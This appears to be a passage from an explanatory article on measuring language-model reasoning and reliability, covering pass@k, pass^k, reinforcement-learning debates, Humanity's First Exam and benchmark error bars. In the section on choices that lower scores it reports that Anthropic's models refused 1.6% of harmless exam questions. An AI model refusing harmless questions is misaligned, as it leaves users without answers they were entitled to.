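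When the models failed, they had usually chosen a correct move but made a mistake rewriting the board, which the prompt represents as a row of letters. At its hardest positions, o4-mini tended to leave an R out of a long run of Rs, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B to a long run of Bs. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. Nobody could make this mistake with physical checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they didn't test it.

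LEAD also uses far more tokens than voting alone: about 43.5 million per solution for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers a side, compared with 2.1 million. Splitting the task as finely as possible wasn't always best. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves in each response and then continue from where it had stopped.

### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and that a quirk in how developers trained older models had caused them. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this problem and that the tests would be worth rerunning. The article gives no measurements to support his statement.

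The point of failure has plausibly moved a long way. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with 80% accuracy. If it were equally reliable at moving disks, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time, but adding numbers may well be easier than keeping track of a tower. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still had abrupt drops in accuracy in the puzzle tests by Utsho and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 struggled with some positions in Checkers Jumping, although only at low effort. All three models are older than GPT-5.5, so none of these results contradicts Bubeck.

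A fair test would give GPT-5.5 or a later model Apple's puzzles without tools, at high effort and with a higher token limit. It would also need to include Tower of Hanoi puzzles with well over eight disks, since a model can solve eight and still fail at ten or eleven.

### Execution, planning and reasoning in general

The best-supported claim is that, without tools, the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves in one response, even for a puzzle they knew how to solve and with plenty of room for the answer. Marcus considers this a serious failing in itself, because people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. Users who need a long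 procedure carried out exactly have good reason to agree, but they can ask the model for a program, or split the task and check each step.

There is also some evidence of poor planning, though little of it comes from the Tower of Hanoi, because the models could recall the method. River Crossing with three pairs and Blocks World with four blocks are better tests. The models often failed to solve these puzzles, and the solutions are too short for the token limit or compounding errors to explain the failures. This evidence covers only a few models from early 2025 and two kinds of puzzle.

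Failure on large puzzles shows a general limit of reasoning only if a general reasoner would keep succeeding as the puzzles grow. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so by this standard those people can't reason either. It is reasonable to demand that a machine sold as a product do better than people, but that doesn't show that reasoning requires it.

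Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus their argument was that the models' process, judging by their thoughts, "is not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits. But a chain of thought is an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer, as the maze experiments showed. A model that fails to list a few hundred moves may also still be able to reason about other things. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in 2026, and according to Bubeck it did so using its own chain of thought, without a proof checker.

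Subbarao Kambhampati, who is usually among the critics, reads Apple's result more narrowly. Kambhampati thinks the paper found how many steps of a procedure training had taught these models to imitate. Newer models can imitate more steps, but most of the time they probably still haven't learned the procedure itself.

Even if a model failed only on larger puzzles, that wouldn't settle whether it had learned the procedure, because a model that had learned it but made rare mistakes would also fail eventually. A better test is to compare the first 255 moves, which are the same for towers of eight, ten and twelve disks. A model that has learned the procedure should make these moves about equally well whichever number of disks the prompt mentions.

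## Succeeding at least once in many attempts

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18% of its attempts, so it would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Researchers often give models many attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt is correct.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over items. For one item with success probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. They gave Codex 164 problems and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of automatic tests.

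Making exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy result. The researchers made $n = 200$ attempts instead, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated pass@k for each problem as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three are correct. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

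Putting the measured 30% into $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler and gives 51%, but this estimate is too low on average because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice. The error is larger when the tester makes few attempts. If the true success probability is 50% and the tester makes only two attempts, the simple estimate of pass@2 averages 62.5%, while the correct value is 75%.

The formula also requires separate attempts at the whole problem. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against software that counts the tests for one program as separate attempts. Under that count, a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works.

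The best temperature depends on $k$. For one small Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose a steady model always solves the same half of a benchmark's items and never solves the others, while an erratic model has a 50% success probability on every item. Their scores are:

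| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

Someone who has to act on the first answer will be right half the time with either model. A programmer with a good set of tests can rerun the erratic model until a program passes, which takes two attempts on average and rarely more than ten, but rerunning the steady model doesn't help.

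The 99.9% is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. Ten attempts with the erratic model produce about five right answers and five wrong ones, and that person can't tell which are right. Repeated attempts may also be too expensive. Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer normally runs a coding agent once and needs it to work. But reliability@k, the measure they propose for this case, uses the same formula, so at $k = 5$ it still gives full credit for one success in five.

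### How coverage grows with more attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Some of their results:

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
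| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the problems with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts at each problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

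If every problem in SWE-bench Lite had had a success probability of 15.9%, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them. Coverage grew much more slowly because the problems differed. The first few attempts solve most of the problems that a model often gets right, and after that, progress depends on problems it hardly ever gets right. Brown and colleagues found that coverage $c$ often follows a curve of the form

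$$c \approx e^{a k^b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve that passes through the figures for 1 and 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite predicts 27% for five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. It predicts only 65% for 1,000 attempts. And some problems stay out of reach: none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

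### Picking out the correct answer

Coverage is useful only if something can recognise the correct attempt. Tests can do this for programs, and Lean can do it for formal proofs. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such checker, so Brown and colleagues tried other ways of choosing an answer. These included *majority voting*, which takes the most common final answer, and using a second model to score each attempt. When the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

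Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model gets 348 × 276 right in 40% of its attempts, and slips in the rest produce six different wrong products, each in 10% of all attempts. With 101 attempts, voting will almost always choose the right answer, 96,048.

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, as it does at the hardest positions in Checkers Jumping. If a model gives the correct $291 for Liam's stationery in 40% of its attempts and $261.90 in the other 60%, voting picks the right answer 35% of the time with three attempts and 2% with 101. Pass@101 is practically 100% for both problems, so it doesn't show which of them voting would get right.

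A model's own probabilities can help a little in choosing among its attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues made 100 attempts per problem with an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems on one attempt. Choosing the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%.

Tests can also be wrong, and more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass. If each wrong program had a 1% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong programs passed. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same program. Their results were similar without those problems, so unreliable tests don't explain the rise in coverage.

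### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In a common version called GRPO, the weight given to attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

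where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two get a weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve anything new. They compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before this training. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, on MATH500 and on 821 held-out problems from a set of olympiad-level mathematics:

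| Training steps | Olympiad problems, pass@1 | Olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 almost tripled on the olympiad problems, but pass@256 fell by about five points, or 43 problems. The fall on MATH500 was only four problems. Training made the model more consistent. On another benchmark, it increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

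They argue roughly as follows:

1. If any of a large number of attempts solves a problem, the problem is within the model's ability.
2. With enough attempts, base models solve more problems than trained ones.
3. The trained models solve almost nothing that their base models can't.
4. So this training makes existing successes more frequent but adds no new ability.

Direct evidence supports the third premise. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. On a stretch of 51 coding problems, the trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

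Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind at large $k$, so repetitive output alone does not explain the gap. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its pass@k above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. They conclude that the limit lies in current reinforcement learning methods and leave open whether better ones could overcome it.

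### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

The first premise becomes weaker as $k$ grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 blind guesses is right is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$$

Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME curves. A blind guesser with that many attempts would be expected to solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model solved. Language models don't guess blindly, and their wrong answers tend to repeat, so this doesn't show that their successes were luck. But partial reasoning can make guessing easier. If a model can narrow the answer down to 50 equally likely candidates, 128 random guesses among them will include the right one 92% of the time.

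Guessing may also explain how Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached a surprising 57% on the competition mathematics problems in MATH, since many of the answers are short numbers. Pythia solved nothing on CodeContests, where luck helps much less. Brown and colleagues suggest that it had seen too little code in training, which may also have contributed.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They note that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and their base models overtook the trained ones on coding problems too. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained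 model for 4 of 6. These checks show that base models can reach hard answers by valid reasoning, but a difference of one problem is too small to show that they do so more often than trained models.

Judging the reasoning is also difficult. One of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

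Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. If three of ten attempts have the right answer but only one of those also has valid reasoning, pass@2 drops from 53% to 20%. They applied this stricter measure to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model had caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on the stricter measure. On MATH-500 and a set of easier contest problems, the advantage was less clear because the base model soon produced valid solutions too. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

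The stricter measure depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that checked each solution several times. At large $k$, the judge's mistakes matter as much as lucky guesses. If it wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions, a problem with 100 faulty solutions has a 63% chance of counting as solved. The researchers also tried requiring every check to approve the solution, and the trained model still did well. Requiring unanimity reduces false approvals, but it may penalise a base model whose reasoning is correct but messily written.

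### Longer training and newer methods

In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, longer training lowered pass@256. Wen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by other teams with different results. In one, the pass@k of the model AceReason-Nemotron improved for values of $k$ up to 1,024. The other, ProRL, found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some loss in pass@k. The ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped training too soon. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 15.7% on mathematics, but these are gains in pass@1, which would also rise if training only made existing successes more frequent.

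Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one with a trillion in *Ring-Zero*. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then learns to use them more consistently. The early rise contradicts the claim that training never expands the set of problems a model can solve, at least as measured by pass@k. But some of the rise may have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly rather than to reason in new ways, since base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

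*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@256 can fall even when a model learns something new. Raising an item's success probability from 0 to 1% raises its pass@256 from 0 to 92%. But if the model already solves an item in one of eight attempts, the item's pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that item can only make the model favour certain kinds of solution, which may hurt it on other problems.

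Most of standard training goes to problems the model already solves reliably. During training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

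Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems changed from solvable to unsolved. These changes are hard to interpret because some would occur by chance. A problem with a 0.2% success probability has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but in this setup a wrong answer earns a reward of −1, so training can make the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

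This is evidence against the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't add ability, but not against the finding that the usual methods often lower pass@k at large $k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training, much like majority voting, helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer appears less often than a wrong one. The harm therefore falls on the problems where repeated attempts are most useful.

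Rewording the training questions can also help. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four wordings of each question, which led the models to use more varied approaches. Average pass@32 rose by about 3 to 5 points.

The dispute continues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training improves a model's behaviour by changing the probabilities of its outputs, without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Even if this holds for other models, a change in probabilities can matter a great deal to users. On the olympiad problems, training nearly triples the chance that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gets a right answer in a single attempt, but a user with a reliable checker and 256 attempts would do better with the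 base model.

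## Succeeding every time

An airline chatbot that changes flights has to get each passenger's request right the first time, because a passenger can't make the request 256 times and keep the attempt that worked. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts at an item are correct, averaged over items.

### Estimating pass^k

For one item with success probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. The steady model from the pass@k comparison always solves the same half of the items, and the erratic one has a 50% success probability on every item:

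| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Each further attempt is another chance to fail, so pass^k falls as $k$ grows, unless each item is one the model either always solves or never solves. For very large $k$, it approaches the share of items the model never gets wrong.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure. They estimate it for each item from $n$ attempts, $c$ of them correct, as

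$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. If a model gets seven of ten attempts right, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 47%. Squaring the measured 70% success rate gives 49%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this simpler estimate is too high on average. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is too low on average.

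Even the correct formula is very noisy for a single item when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a framework for testing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success probability of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. In other sets of ten trials, the same agent might succeed nine times, for an estimate of 20%, or ten times, for an estimate of 100%. The average over many such sets is 17%, so the formula works well for a benchmark with many items but is unreliable for any one of them.

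### Customer service in τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the policy allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A program checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state and whether the agent told her the amounts.

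GPT-4o, the best model in the test, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had a 61% chance of completing each task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1. Much of the variation therefore came from customers wording the same request differently, which a real service would also face.

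GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that the benchmark has since had two successors and a set of corrections. *SEATauBench* adapts the tasks to Southeast Asian languages and divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency separately from ability. The steady model would get a perfect 1 on this ratio despite failing half the items, so the ratio is useful only alongside the score.

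### How the team built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam is the strictest test of repeated success on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues started from people's social media posts of elementary mistakes by AI models. They identified 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reordering a sequence, and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

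This gave 321 questions. The team then wrote four variants of each, with new names, reordered clauses or different images, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once. The team dropped six questions for which it couldn't find four such variants, leaving 315 families of five.

Four people tried each original question. Overall, they got 80.3% right, typically in about a minute and a half. The team removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. It removed another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. The team also dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving 544 questions, 316 of them with images.

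People's 90.8% accuracy on the original questions that the team kept is probably a little too high, because the team used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. The figure also covers only single attempts at the originals, so it can't be compared directly with a model's record over sixteen attempts.

### From one attempt to sixteen

The pass^4 formula gives a question 100% if all six of a model's attempts were right, 33% if five were, 7% if four were, and otherwise nothing. Multiplying the results for a family's four questions gives the estimated chance of sixteen correct answers, four on each question. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts therefore cuts its score from 100% to 33%. Some of the results, in percent:

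| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 90.9 | 75.8 | 44.7 |
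| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability. Their evidence is that these models nearly always get at least one of the sixteen attempts in a family right. But a model that could solve only one of a family's four questions would also meet that standard. The results for single questions are more informative, and they suggest that the best model's failures mostly do reflect a lack of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times. Most of its failures were therefore on about 11 questions that it hardly ever got right, so trying again would rarely have helped.

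Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a 31-point gap between solving a question once and solving it every time, so chance matters much more for it. The team reports a roughly even split between steady and occasional failures, but that is an average over 18 models and doesn't describe the best one.

### Why sixteen successes are more common than they should be

If each attempt independently had a 97.8% chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all sixteen right 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its failures cluster in a few questions and most families have none.

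We can also check how much of the clustering is within single questions and how much is within families. The middle column below takes each model's measured chance of getting one question right four times and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent:

| Model | If all attempts were independent | If only the questions were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 90% | 92% |
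| Gemini 4 Carbon | 49% | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 59% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 8% | 19% |

For the three stronger models, nearly all of the clustering of failures is within single questions. A model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely to fail the others, although all four test the same skill. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures don't come from lacking that skill. Something specific to the question, such as one object partly hiding another, seems a more likely cause.

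How much the clustering helps depends on how people use the model. A company that gives a model the same few dozen tasks every day can find the ones it often fails by testing each task several times. Someone who asks sixteen unrelated questions of this kind, once each, doesn't benefit, and GPT-6.2 Astra would answer all sixteen correctly only about 70% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, people, who are 90.8% accurate, would have a 21% chance of getting all sixteen answers right. Human errors may also cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but nobody has measured it.

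### More thinking and harder pictures

More thinking mainly made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent. At both low effort and its highest effort, it solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts. But it got all sixteen answers in a family right 74.3% of the time at low effort and 92.4% at its highest. Thinking was still short at the highest effort, averaging 204 tokens per answer, compared with 14 at low effort.

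High effort affected models very differently. It raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for sixteen attempts from 35.3% to 67.6% but made no measurable difference to Gemini 4 Neon's.

Thinking also helped much less on visual questions. Higher effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A model that has misread an image may lack the information to correct its mistake, however long it reasons.

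Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Since 58% of the questions include an image, those questions were about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as the rest. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, out of four broad categories.

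The 73% therefore depends on the mix of questions. An exam with fewer image questions would give higher scores and a different impression of what models find hard. Most image questions also use images generated by Google's Gemini, and these may have oddities that photographs don't.

### Two choices that lower the scores

The team kept questions because models had failed them, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail ordinary simple questions. They almost certainly fail those less often. When the audit flagged no variant in a family, the team also dropped a variant that models found easy, which lowered the scores further.

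Still, this selection is less unfair to the newest models than it might seem, because 16 of the 18 main models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen specifically to defeat them. Some questions will also have been included because a model failed them by chance, and later models should find those no harder than any others. If five models each failed a random 1% of their attempts, 18% of ordinary questions would produce at least one failure in their 20 combined attempts. Questions with a real trap are far more likely to produce a failure and be included, so they make up a much larger share of the exam than of everyday use.

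Refusals, which are responses that the provider's safety filter blocked, also count as failures. They occurred only with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score for sixteen attempts from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model should not refuse harmless questions, which is fair if we want to know whether a user gets an answer. But we can't tell from a refusal whether the model would have answered correctly, so the fair figure for Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning is probably between 63.0% and 67.4%. The choice has little effect on the ranking. Even if we also count cut-off answers and technical errors as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models swap places.

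### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a model gets an item right sixteen times in a row. If its failure rate were 17%, it would still have a 5% chance of doing this. So at 95% confidence, sixteen clean attempts rule out only failure rates above 17%. In general, $n$ clean attempts rule out failure rates above

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Turning this around gives the number of attempts a tester needs, all of them correct:

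| To show a failure rate below | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one attempt fails, a tester would need about 4,700 attempts in total to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The six attempts per question in Humanity's First Exam can rule out only failure rates above 39%, even if all six succeed. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more precise than the result for any one question.

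Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) gives exactly zero when every attempt succeeds, even though the model may still fail on other attempts.

The table also applies only if the attempts are independent and resemble the model's future work. Three thousand attempts at one item can show that the model is reliable on that item, but they are no evidence about any other. Suppose a model always fails 2% of the tasks it will be given and never fails the rest. A tester picks 30 of these tasks at random and runs the model 100 times on each. There is a 55% chance that the 30 include none of the tasks the model fails, and the tester would then see 3,000 successes in a row. According to the table, the failure rate would be below 0.1%, when the true rate is 20 times that.

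### More attempts or more items

A benchmark score is uncertain partly because the tester happened to choose these items, and partly because each attempt is a random draw. For $N$ items with $n$ attempts each, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{Nn}$$

where $B$ is the variance between items and $W$ the average variance within items, the same two parts as in the earlier split. More attempts reduce only the part with $W$, while more items reduce both parts.

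Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew at random between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the average score was 48%. If we treat the 400 attempts as independent, the standard error is 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3, because all the attempts at a task share its difficulty. The 95% interval is therefore about 14 points either way, not 5.

For success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives these standard errors:

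| Items | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

The 2.5-point figure would have been right if the tester had used 400 different tasks. After the first few attempts at each task, further attempts reduce the variance very little. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the same case and finds that a second attempt cuts the variance by a third, while no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

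All of this applies when we want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If we care only about these 20 tasks, their choice adds no uncertainty, and enough attempts can make the standard error as small as we like. Neither more attempts nor more benchmark tasks will correct for a systematic difference between the benchmark's tasks and the ones people need done.

Averages can also hide changes on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its rate fell on 28 of them, some no doubt by chance. Across all five business areas, training hardly changed the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 attempts, but it seemed to make success more consistent. This fits the earlier finding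 that such training mostly makes existing successes more frequent.

### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, which are also not independent. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school word problems, each in ten languages. If a model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the 2,500 items would provide no more information than 250 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.2 times as large as the simple formula gives.

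Real groups are usually less uniform. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which measure how similar the results in each group are:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i\neq j}(s_i-S)(s_j-S)}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores on two items in the same group, and $S$ is the average score. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below, so the standard error grows when a model tends to get related items right or wrong together. In tests of Anthropic models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it tripled the standard error.

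Kelly and colleagues redrew whole families in Humanity's First Exam at random many times and measured how much the scores varied. The resulting 95% intervals extend about 4.3 points either side of GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% and 5.2 points either side of GPT-6.2 Sol's 86.9%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference of 5.5 points is 1.6 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant.

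But both models answered the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Some families are hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out when we look at the differences. If the two models' results across families had a correlation of 0.5, the same 5.5-point difference would be 2.2 standard errors and therefore significant. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired test of this kind for repeated success. The test counts the tasks an agent solves every time under one setting but not under another, and vice versa.

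These calculations are decades old, but testers often leave them out. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for them, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

The 1,000 requests about Richard Feynman showed that answers can vary even at temperature 0, because the size of a batch affects how the computer rounds. Fixing the random seed, the starting value for the random number generator, doesn't prevent this, because the seed has no effect on which requests share a batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

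The rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 changed (0.19%). In all 62, the logits of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all choices. A second run of the texts one at a time gave the same choices as the first.

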